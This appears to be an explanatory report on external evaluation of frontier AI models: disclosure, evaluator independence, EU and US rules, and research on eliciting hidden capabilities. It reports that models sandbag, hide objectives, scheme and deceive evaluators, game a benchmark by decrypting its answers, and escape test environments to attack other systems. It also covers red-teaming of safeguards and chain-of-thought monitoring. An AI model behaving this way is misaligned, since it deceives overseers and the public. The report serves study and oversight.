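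Reed and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues both found that companies could do much better by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, at least one of the three reports gave at least part of the information. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that combined the best parts of all 12 safety policies would score 54%, three times the median. If one company publishes a detail, others will find it harder to argue that publishing it is impractical, though a detail that is harmless for one model could be dangerous for a more capable one.

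### Details that help attackers or spoil tests

The main objection to publication is that some evidence would help attackers, and that published test questions can contaminate the next model's training data.

Supporters reply that evaluators can withhold these details and still publish a lot. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the modification and the steps of the answer redacted. A reader can still see what kind of answer the test requires, roughly how long it is, and that the question is about average in difficulty.

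The AAIMES Network suggests that evaluators keep a dangerous dataset private but describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with some made-up examples. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need full details to fix a weakness. It also wants evaluators to keep a large share of the questions secret to prevent contamination, because a developer could use even a partial release to generate similar training data. Evaluators can also use the secret questions to detect contamination. If a model scores 80% on the published half of a test and 60% on an equally hard secret half, it has probably learned from the published questions.

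Evaluators can also wait to publish an attack method until the developer has fixed the weakness, or a full set of questions until they stop using it. The evidence may then come too late to influence the developer's decision to release the model, but other scientists could still check whether the evaluators were right.

When a detail has to stay secret, evaluators can at least describe what is missing. Under STREAM, a developer can still get credit for a sensitive item if it gives the information to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. Readers have to trust that body about the item, but they can check the rest of the report themselves.

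## The view that information must come with independence and power to act

Publishing the evidence lets outside scientists judge a company's models, but the company doesn't have to respond. Some critics therefore think the debate about disclosure leaves out the harder part. In their view, outsiders protect the public only if they are independent enough to criticise the company and someone has the power to act on their findings.

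### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper on European Union institutions by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or journalist, or a body, such as a court or audit office.

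Disclosure provides the information needed for the explanation. Bovens treats transparency as only a condition for accountability, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it. Consequences have to be possible, not certain. They can be informal, such as bad publicity, and another body can impose them. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but they can expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on those responsible. An evaluator could therefore contribute to accountability without being able to block a release, if someone else can block it and is paying attention.

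The table applies the definition to two kinds of disclosure.

| | A published system card | METR's work inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company explain itself? | Only where a law requires it | Only because it promised to |
| Is there a specific forum? | No, anyone can read it | Yes |
| Can the forum ask questions? | Yes, but the company need not answer | Yes |
| Can the forum pass judgment? | Yes, on what the company chose to publish | Yes, and Anthropic can't veto the conclusions |
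| What consequences are possible? | Bad publicity, or a fine if the card breaks a law | Bad publicity |

The definition allows voluntary arrangements, since Bovens accepts that an obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. But the actor has to feel obliged to give an account, and can't be free to give whatever account it likes. A company that can end an evaluation when the questions become awkward has nearly that much freedom.

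### Ties, staff and revocable access

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states part of the objection in its title, and raises the question of how to ensure that the access that companies promised in September produces useful results. Evaluators still have to turn access into evidence. Suppose they can open a million transcripts of a model's work, and one in 1,000 shows it doing something dangerous. If they have time to read 200 chosen at random, there is an 82% chance that none of those will show the dangerous behavior.

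Gyges thinks METR has too few people for the job. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands, and Gyges suspects that only a small fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluations. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders. The team at Anthropic has six people, so teams of that size at four companies would take 24 of those 25.

Gyges considers the personal ties more serious. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside. Gyges doubts that METR could meet this standard at Anthropic.

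The argument about money is less direct. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, or credits for using their models. Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. That programme had received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

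The objection about authority applies whatever anyone's motives are. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for the government, and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR's staff know it. Gyges would have preferred Anthropic to sign an agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

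### How evaluators answer

METR agrees with much of this. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explained that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". It described METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. METR has gained much more access since then, but it still cannot make a company do anything. Gyges' criticism therefore applies better to Amodei's comparison than to METR's description of its own work.

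METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. It also discloses the free tokens it receives. These rules address payment, but they leave conflicts arising from friendships and career hopes mostly to disclosure.

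The investigation of the Hugging Face attack raised a similar concern. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from leading companies are well suited to evaluate models.

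METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said the report was "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The review is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic to say anything unwelcome, though it doesn't show that METR would be as frank if its access were at risk.

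In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it generally asks to be paid a fair market price for evaluations because it wants evaluation to become a healthy industry. It refuses pay that depends on the result, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Anthropic lists independence among its requirements for evaluators and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Rules about equity or pay can't remove evaluators' dependence on developers for access. Apollo needs clients and METR doesn't, but both need developers to let them test unreleased models.

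Companies can also influence the final text. METR published three assessments of Anthropic's models or practices in the autumn of 2026 and disclosed the terms of each, which differed. Anthropic could veto or redact the review of its risk report. It could redact non-public information from METR's October assessment, and did so heavily. For the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result.

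### Rules about conflicts of interest

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is meant to let readers judge such conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard misses too many of them. On its checklist, evaluators report whether anyone on the evaluation is also working for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

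METR's October assessment of Anthropic included someone who was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist answer was still "No". Another METR employee, who had recently left OpenAI, is credited on the report about METR's pilot with four companies, including OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. The disclosure rules of medical and scientific journals would usually cover such ties. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

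Bak-Coleman also finds that AEF-1 bars financial control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment on that ground. The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

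None of these cases shows that an evaluator changed a finding. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR was more open than the checklist required. But readers shouldn't have to rely on voluntary openness, and it would be easy to add questions about recent work and job offers to the checklist. Bak-Coleman also raises the problem that an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back, and it would be much harder to write a rule for that.

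### Results that bind nobody

Gabriel Alfour goes further in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* and argues that outside evaluations are currently harmful. He advises ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and suggests that funders support it instead.

Alfour's first argument is that evaluators assume laws that don't exist. In its published account of how its work would reduce risk, Apollo Research assumed that regulations require outside audits and action after a worrying result. Alfour replied that no such regulation existed. He knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, postponed or constrained.

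He also thinks evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. When experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, he wants the company to prove that its research is safe. Under outside evaluations, the company can continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. The difference is large when tests are unreliable. If evaluators' methods would bring out a dangerous capability only half the time, half of the models that have it would pass, and their developers could release them. If developers had to prove that the capability was absent, finding nothing with those methods would not be enough.

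His third argument concerns independence. He says insiders told him they can't criticise AI companies publicly without losing access to the models. He also quotes METR's chief executive as saying that earlier work had not provided meaningful oversight, partly because non-disclosure agreements left METR without formal permission to alert anyone.

In replies under the article, one reader pointed out that AI laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and said that evaluators' work had helped get such laws passed. The same reader compared this work to the early stages of drug regulation in the United States. Manufacturers there did not have to prove that a drug was both safe and effective until 1962, when a requirement that built on earlier rules followed a public outcry over a disaster. Another reader argued that lawmakers will find it easier to make evaluations compulsory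 if capable evaluators are already at work.

Torchbearer Community, a group that Alfour co-founded, summarises his criticism in a general introduction to AI evaluations. The group still considers evaluations the public's best source of information about advanced models. Much of what people know about dangerous capabilities came from evaluators who got access and published what they found.

Alfour and his critics disagree mainly about what would happen without evaluators. He is right that a clean result can do harm by reassuring companies and politicians if they would otherwise have been more cautious. But if they would have carried on with less information, evaluators have improved matters a little. His claim about the law is easier to check, and by December 2026 it was no longer entirely true.

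### Europe: a code and a power to demand access

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", meaning serious risks that could affect the whole EU. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

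Under that chapter, a developer tests its model itself and also has qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. The developer gives them adequate access, information and time. According to the code, evaluators may need the model's internal values, its chain of thought and a helpful-only version where appropriate, along with relevant training data and earlier test results. The code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations.

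The code defines "appropriate" broadly, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or newer methods that go beyond it. Charnock and colleagues tried to turn these three standards into lists of what evaluators would get, which they called access levels AL1 to AL3. A developer and an evaluator could both cite the code and still want different levels.

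A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and still found nobody qualified. Under the second exemption, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The first, like any light test for a minor update, relies largely on the developer's own evidence.

The developer sends the results to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, in a report on the model. The developer includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explains why there was no outside evaluation. The public may see only a summary.

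Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined for refusing access alone.

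This meets every part of Bovens' definition, and it answers Gyges' objection about authority because the developer can't revoke the access. The Commission still needs people who know what to ask for.

The first known uses of the Commission's powers are recent. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. The companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and attacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such testing, because it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission's powers are weakest during internal testing,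 where the most serious known incidents began.

### The American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also say how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company could comply by reporting that there were none.

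The state gets some information that the public doesn't. Developers send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years and describe, as far as they can, what kind of information they removed.

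SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives attestations more weight, because a developer that lies about such a risk could face action by the state's attorney general. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require companies above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

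According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. But an audit that only confirms that a company followed its own framework could reveal little about what its models can do, especially if the framework is vague.

### Washington: private testing and a voluntary accord

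The US government tests AI models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes terms that evaluators elsewhere would want. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with weaker safeguards or none.

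On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that companies can choose whether to take part. The White House then decided to share the vetting framework only with a select group of companies, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

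A writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, who the evaluators are or what criteria they use. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework. The government is a forum with real power, so a company may well have to answer to it in private. But outsiders cannot tell whether the government asked good questions or acted on the answers.

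Government evaluators are not necessarily independent either. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but are not free of industry influence. It argues for independent research capacity outside the industry, with a broader remit than national security. Political influence is possible too. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI after four days. The Next Web wrote that the reported reason was his connection to a company the administration was fighting. He had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job.

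On 29 September, the leaders of major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The audits are both internal and external, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legally binding rules for now (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

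Congress has considered going further. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026 that is not law, has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

The table compares the main arrangements as of December 2026.

| | What the developer discloses | To whom | Who can verify it | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
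| **EU code** | Risk assessments, test results, outside reports | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Outside evaluators the developer appoints | Closer scrutiny under the AI Act |
| **EU AI Act** | Documents and model access on demand | The Commission | The Commission or its experts | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
| **California SB 53** | Framework, risk summaries, incidents | The public; some of it only to the state | No compulsory outside check | Up to $1 million per violation |
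| **New York RAISE Act** (from 2027) | Framework, incidents | The public and the state | State officials | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| **Illinois SB 315** (audits from 2028) | Information for a yearly audit | The auditor | An independent auditor | Depends on the audit and state enforcement |
| **White House accord** | Information for audits and board oversight | Auditors and the board | Internal and external auditors | Mainly bad publicity |

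The European Commission is the only body that clearly has the power both to demand access to a model and to restrict that model. Evaluators outside the Commission who find something alarming have to persuade the developer to act or hope that someone with more power reads their report.

### Whether outside findings have changed decisions

Apollo Research favours deep access, but in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it concedes the critics' main point, that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. A clear test would be whether a company delays, changes or cancels a release because of what outsiders found. To show this, the company would have to record its release plan before the evaluators report, then publish what it did and why, and whether its own staff had already found the same problem.

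Few known cases come close to contradicting Alfour's claim that no outside evaluation had ever constrained a model. One partial exception is from 2025, when Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic released a later version, after further training that it said had largely dealt with the problem. But Anthropic wrote in its system card that Apollo's findings largely matched its own, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

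The best evidence concerns safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic described how CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had repeatedly attacked its safeguards, with access to early versions. They found one way round them so serious that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of patching it. OpenAI reported fixing, within one business day, security holes that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. In both cases the company acted on something it had missed, but the findings were easy to accept. A company has good reason to fix a hole that attackers could use, and neither repair required it to give up a product.

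Outsiders can also change how a company tests. METR published its recommendations for OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities in gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, along with how OpenAI followed up on them. If evaluators routinely published both, readers could count how often companies take their advice.

The largest known change of plan came after real incidents. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after their models misbehaved. Outside investigators helped establish what had happened at OpenAI, but by then its agents had attacked another company.

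## Does deeper access change the capability estimate?

The case for deeper access is stronger if evaluators who have it reach different conclusions from those who don't. Most experiments use fairly small models with public weights, which researchers have altered to hide something. The results suggest that the kind of access matters a lot. Training a model further and giving it more computing power have often raised estimates of what it can do, while tools for reading its internals have been less successful.

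### What sampling alone can show

If a model fails n independent attempts at a task, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/n. With a success rate of p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So it takes about 60 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 5% or more, and about 300 to rule out 1% or more.

The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent. Suppose an evaluator runs 30 tasks ten times each, and the model always gets the same result on a given task. The 300 failures then provide no more evidence than 30 would, and the upper bound is 10%, not 1%.

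Access to output probabilities can reveal a rare one-word answer in a single request, and it also helps with a longer output if the evaluator knows the exact wording. Suppose the dangerous output is a particular six-token command (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the model gives each token a 10% chance after the ones before it. The whole command then has a one-in-a-million chance. The evaluator would need about a million samples to expect to see it once, but can calculate its probability by multiplying the six token probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that sampling can't distinguish a chance of one in ten billion from one that is billions of times smaller, since both almost always produce zero successes.

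Output probabilities can also help an evaluator extrapolate from a small test to millions of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes the probability that each query in a small set produces the behaviour being tested, then uses the highest of these to forecast how the risk grows as people send many more queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding a single failure is not enough for this, because it doesn't show how likely failures are.

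Neither more samples nor output probabilities help if the prompts are wrong. A model may have knowledge that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

### Bringing back suppressed knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how well different methods recover suppressed knowledge. They started with a small Llama model that correctly answered 70% of a set of questions about hazardous biology, and used eight published techniques to suppress this knowledge, producing 65 models at various stages of suppression. They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways, five of which changed only the prompt and six of which changed the model itself.

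The table gives the range of scores for the best model from each of the eight techniques. Someone guessing at random would score about 25%.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before suppression | 70% |
| After suppression | 24% to 32% |
| After the best of the five prompt methods | 27% to 39% |
| After the best of the six methods that changed the model | 36% to 71% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that most of these models had little knowledge of the subject. Changing the models themselves raised the scores of seven of the eight to at least 57%. The suppression had damaged the eighth so badly that it often had trouble producing fluent text. The comparison also favors prompts, because two of the five prompt methods used gradients, which aren't available with black-box access.

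Most of the advantage came from fine-tuning. It did at least as well as the best prompt method on 64 of the 65 models, and took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. It seems unlikely that the evaluators taught the models the answers instead of recovering them, because they used so little training and the scores rose only to about the original 70%.

Che and colleagues then tried a private prompt method from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, but the prompt method did better on the other five, so a skilled evaluator with good prompts can sometimes outperform fine-tuning. They also found that results from changing the models helped predict how well the strongest prompt methods worked. Fine-tuning can therefore be useful in an evaluation even if customers won't be able to fine-tune the product.

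All 65 models came from one small base model, and their knowledge had been deliberately suppressed. A frontier model that never learned the material would probably gain much less from such brief training. Still, an evaluator with AL2 access, which includes fine-tuning, can test claims like OpenAI's assurance to METR that it had not artificially suppressed GPT-5's relevant capabilities.

### Models that underperform on purpose

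Fine-tuning also works on many models that researchers have built to sandbag. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises an earlier comparison, *The Elicitation Game* (2025). In that comparison, Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting could recover some hidden capabilities, and that fine-tuning could too, including on programming tasks where the other methods failed. Adjusting the models' internal activity did not work, so they recommended fine-tuning.

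Le and colleagues found a better way to make such adjustments. On eleven models, their method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. It recovered 99% and 94% on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third. None of the internal edits they tried worked on one other type of model. The method also needs a few examples of the model performing at its full ability, which an outside evaluator may not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that information about a model's internal structure can improve both fine-tuning and methods that don't change the weights.

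White-box access has become more useful since 2025, at least on artificial models. But if fine-tuning recovers about as much of the suppressed capability, an evaluator may not need to see the internals to get a good capability estimate. Internal edits take less compute and can show where in the model the suppression happens, which could matter more to someone trying to fix it than to an evaluator.

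In all these studies, the researchers knew what they were looking for. A real evaluator would not know whether a model was hiding anything.

### Blind tests with different access

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind test in which four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. The team that failed had only API access, while the others also had the model's weights and training data.

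The failure of only the team with the least access is weaker evidence that access matters than it sounds. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a 25% chance it would be that team. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Finding a hidden objective is also different from measuring a capability, because a hidden objective is a tendency.

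*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) addresses capabilities more directly. One group built five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. A second group of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models, first without training any of the models, then with training allowed. They could read the models' internals in both phases.

| | First phase | Second phase |
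|---|---|---|
| **Could train the models** | No | Yes |
| **Working time** | 160 person-hours | 80 more person-hours |
| **Models judged correctly** | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

After the first phase, the investigators were confident that only one of the five models was fit to deploy, and it was one of the two that were sandbagging. Training exposed it and cleared a model they had wrongly suspected, but they became less sure about the other sandbagging model, which they had judged correctly. Two out of five is still a poor result, and the extra 80 hours might have helped even without training.

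Training measured capability much better. Training on one correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, which made it hard to tell which models were sandbagging. This matters less for a capability estimate, because if a single example raises a model's score by ten points, the model can easily reach the higher score, whether or not it was sandbagging.

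The example had to come from the right test. Training on other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, didn't reliably remove the sandbagging. Evaluators therefore must be able to fine-tune on data they choose themselves. They may also have trouble getting correct examples for the most advanced models. Taylor and colleagues took theirs from a stronger model, but there is no stronger model to use when testing the best one, and human experts would need a long time to write a solution to a very hard task.

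### Where black-box methods did better

Some experiments favour black-box methods. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. An AI investigator had ten guesses to identify each model's behaviour, using one of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 52% to 58% with the three best sets of tools, all of them black-box.

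White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. In one case, a tool that breaks internal activity down into recognisable concepts raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, while two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

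*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of model that had secret knowledge but denied having it. A black-box method was best at eliciting the secret in all three cases, and white-box tools also helped, but less.

There are several reasons not to conclude that evaluators can do without deeper access:

- **The black-box tools went beyond ordinary access.** The best ones let the investigator write the start of the model's answer, or have the model write the user's next message. Many commercial products don't allow this, so an evaluator might need the developer's help.
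- **The investigator was fairly weak.** Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It sometimes had the right evidence from a white-box tool and failed to follow it up. A skilled person or a stronger model might have got more out of the same tool.
- **A secret is easier to reveal than a skill.** A model can give away a secret in one sentence. To show that it can break into a network, it has to do so.

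White-box tools can be worth having even if they are no better than black-box ones, since an evaluator with deep access can use both. But on this evidence, an evaluator with limited time would often do better to write more varied prompts than to study the model's internals.

### How far artificial models can be trusted

Nearly all these results come from models that researchers altered for the experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training may change a small, easily readable part of a model, which would make hidden behaviour easier to find than in a model that developed it naturally.

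Training can also make the tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two published sets of test models. Models in one set kept only 86% of the original model's chat-quality score, and their reasoning no longer looked natural. When Wang and colleagues taught the models the same hidden rules with a different training method, much of the damage disappeared. In the other set, an interpretability tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76 across 19 models).

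The same tool can therefore look good or bad depending on how researchers built the test models. A study might overstate or understate the value of internal access, and it is hard to tell which without repeating it on a naturally trained frontier model. The fine-tuning results are less fragile because fine-tuning has worked across several kinds of suppression, but most of those tests also used suppression that researchers introduced themselves.

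### Computing budgets, scaffolds and time

The evidence on computing budgets comes from unaltered commercial models, so it applies more directly to real evaluations. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models could also summarise earlier work when they ran out of context, and submit an answer more than once.

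| Benchmark | Usual upper limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanity's Last Exam** (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| **FrontierMath** (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| **TerminalBench** (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
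| **HealthBench** (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On the programming benchmark, evaluators already used large budgets, so there was less left to gain. On HealthBench, the budget was small and there was still almost no gain, so extra computing doesn't always help.

McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag hacking tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so evaluators can't treat any of the scores as a ceiling. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. Evaluators who keep the same small budget from year to year will probably miss more and more of what models can do.

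Allowing repeated answers raised scores by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, the gain was 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. The relevant figure depends on the threat. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, but someone asking a difficult factual question may have no way to check the answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any answer was right, and scores on most benchmarks were lower when they counted only the first or last answer.

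Other studies found smaller or mixed effects. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reported in January that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. In July, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending. On another security benchmark, though, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. The two Cybench results might differ because the later study tested newer models, which would fit what McFadyen and colleagues found. An evaluator can't know in advance how large a budget is enough, so it would help if the developer shared its results at several budgets.

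The scaffold can matter even more, as ARC Prize's two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra showed. None of the experiments on internal access measured a comparable effect on a frontier model's ordinary capabilities. For a frontier model, a setup guide from the developer might improve the estimate more than access to its internals would.

There is less evidence on whether more time changes the estimate. Taylor and colleagues' investigators had the access they needed, but their 80 person-hours ran out before they could train one of the five models at all, or train any model on two of the tests. Later analysis suggested that with this training they would probably have cleared that model and caught the second sandbagger. This was one game with one team, and nobody tested whether a second team with more time would do better.

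Outside evaluators also lose time to technical problems. Brundage and colleagues list very low rate limits, bugs that appear only after hours of testing, and updates that invalidate earlier results. A provider may also replace an overloaded model with a weaker version without telling anyone, and an evaluator might then attribute the weaker version's low score to the original model.

### What the chain of thought adds

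The chain of thought can show whether a model failed because it lacked the knowledge, misunderstood the task, ran into a broken tool or decided not to try. Only a lack of knowledge is good evidence that the capability is absent.

A model could leave its real reasons out of its chain of thought, but it can only do so much without writing its reasoning down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5, the newest, had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. This limit has doubled roughly every year since 2019. If sandbagging convincingly on a long task takes a lot of reasoning, a model like GPT-5.5 would probably leave some trace of it. But picking a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question takes very little reasoning, so it might leave no trace.

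OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their chain of thought, even when told it is being monitored. Larger models had more control, but all the models had less when they reasoned for longer. These findings support giving evaluators the raw chain of thought, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) cautions that it is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer.

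These studies examined whether the chain of thought is informative, but they didn't compare capability estimates from evaluators who could read it with estimates from evaluators who couldn't.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. An aware model might sandbag, which would make its score too low, or it might look for a way to get a high score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers. In those cases, its score would have overstated how well it could find information.

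Awareness of being tested is becoming more common among AI models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from showing almost no such awareness to showing nearly as much as American models within a few months. According to Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

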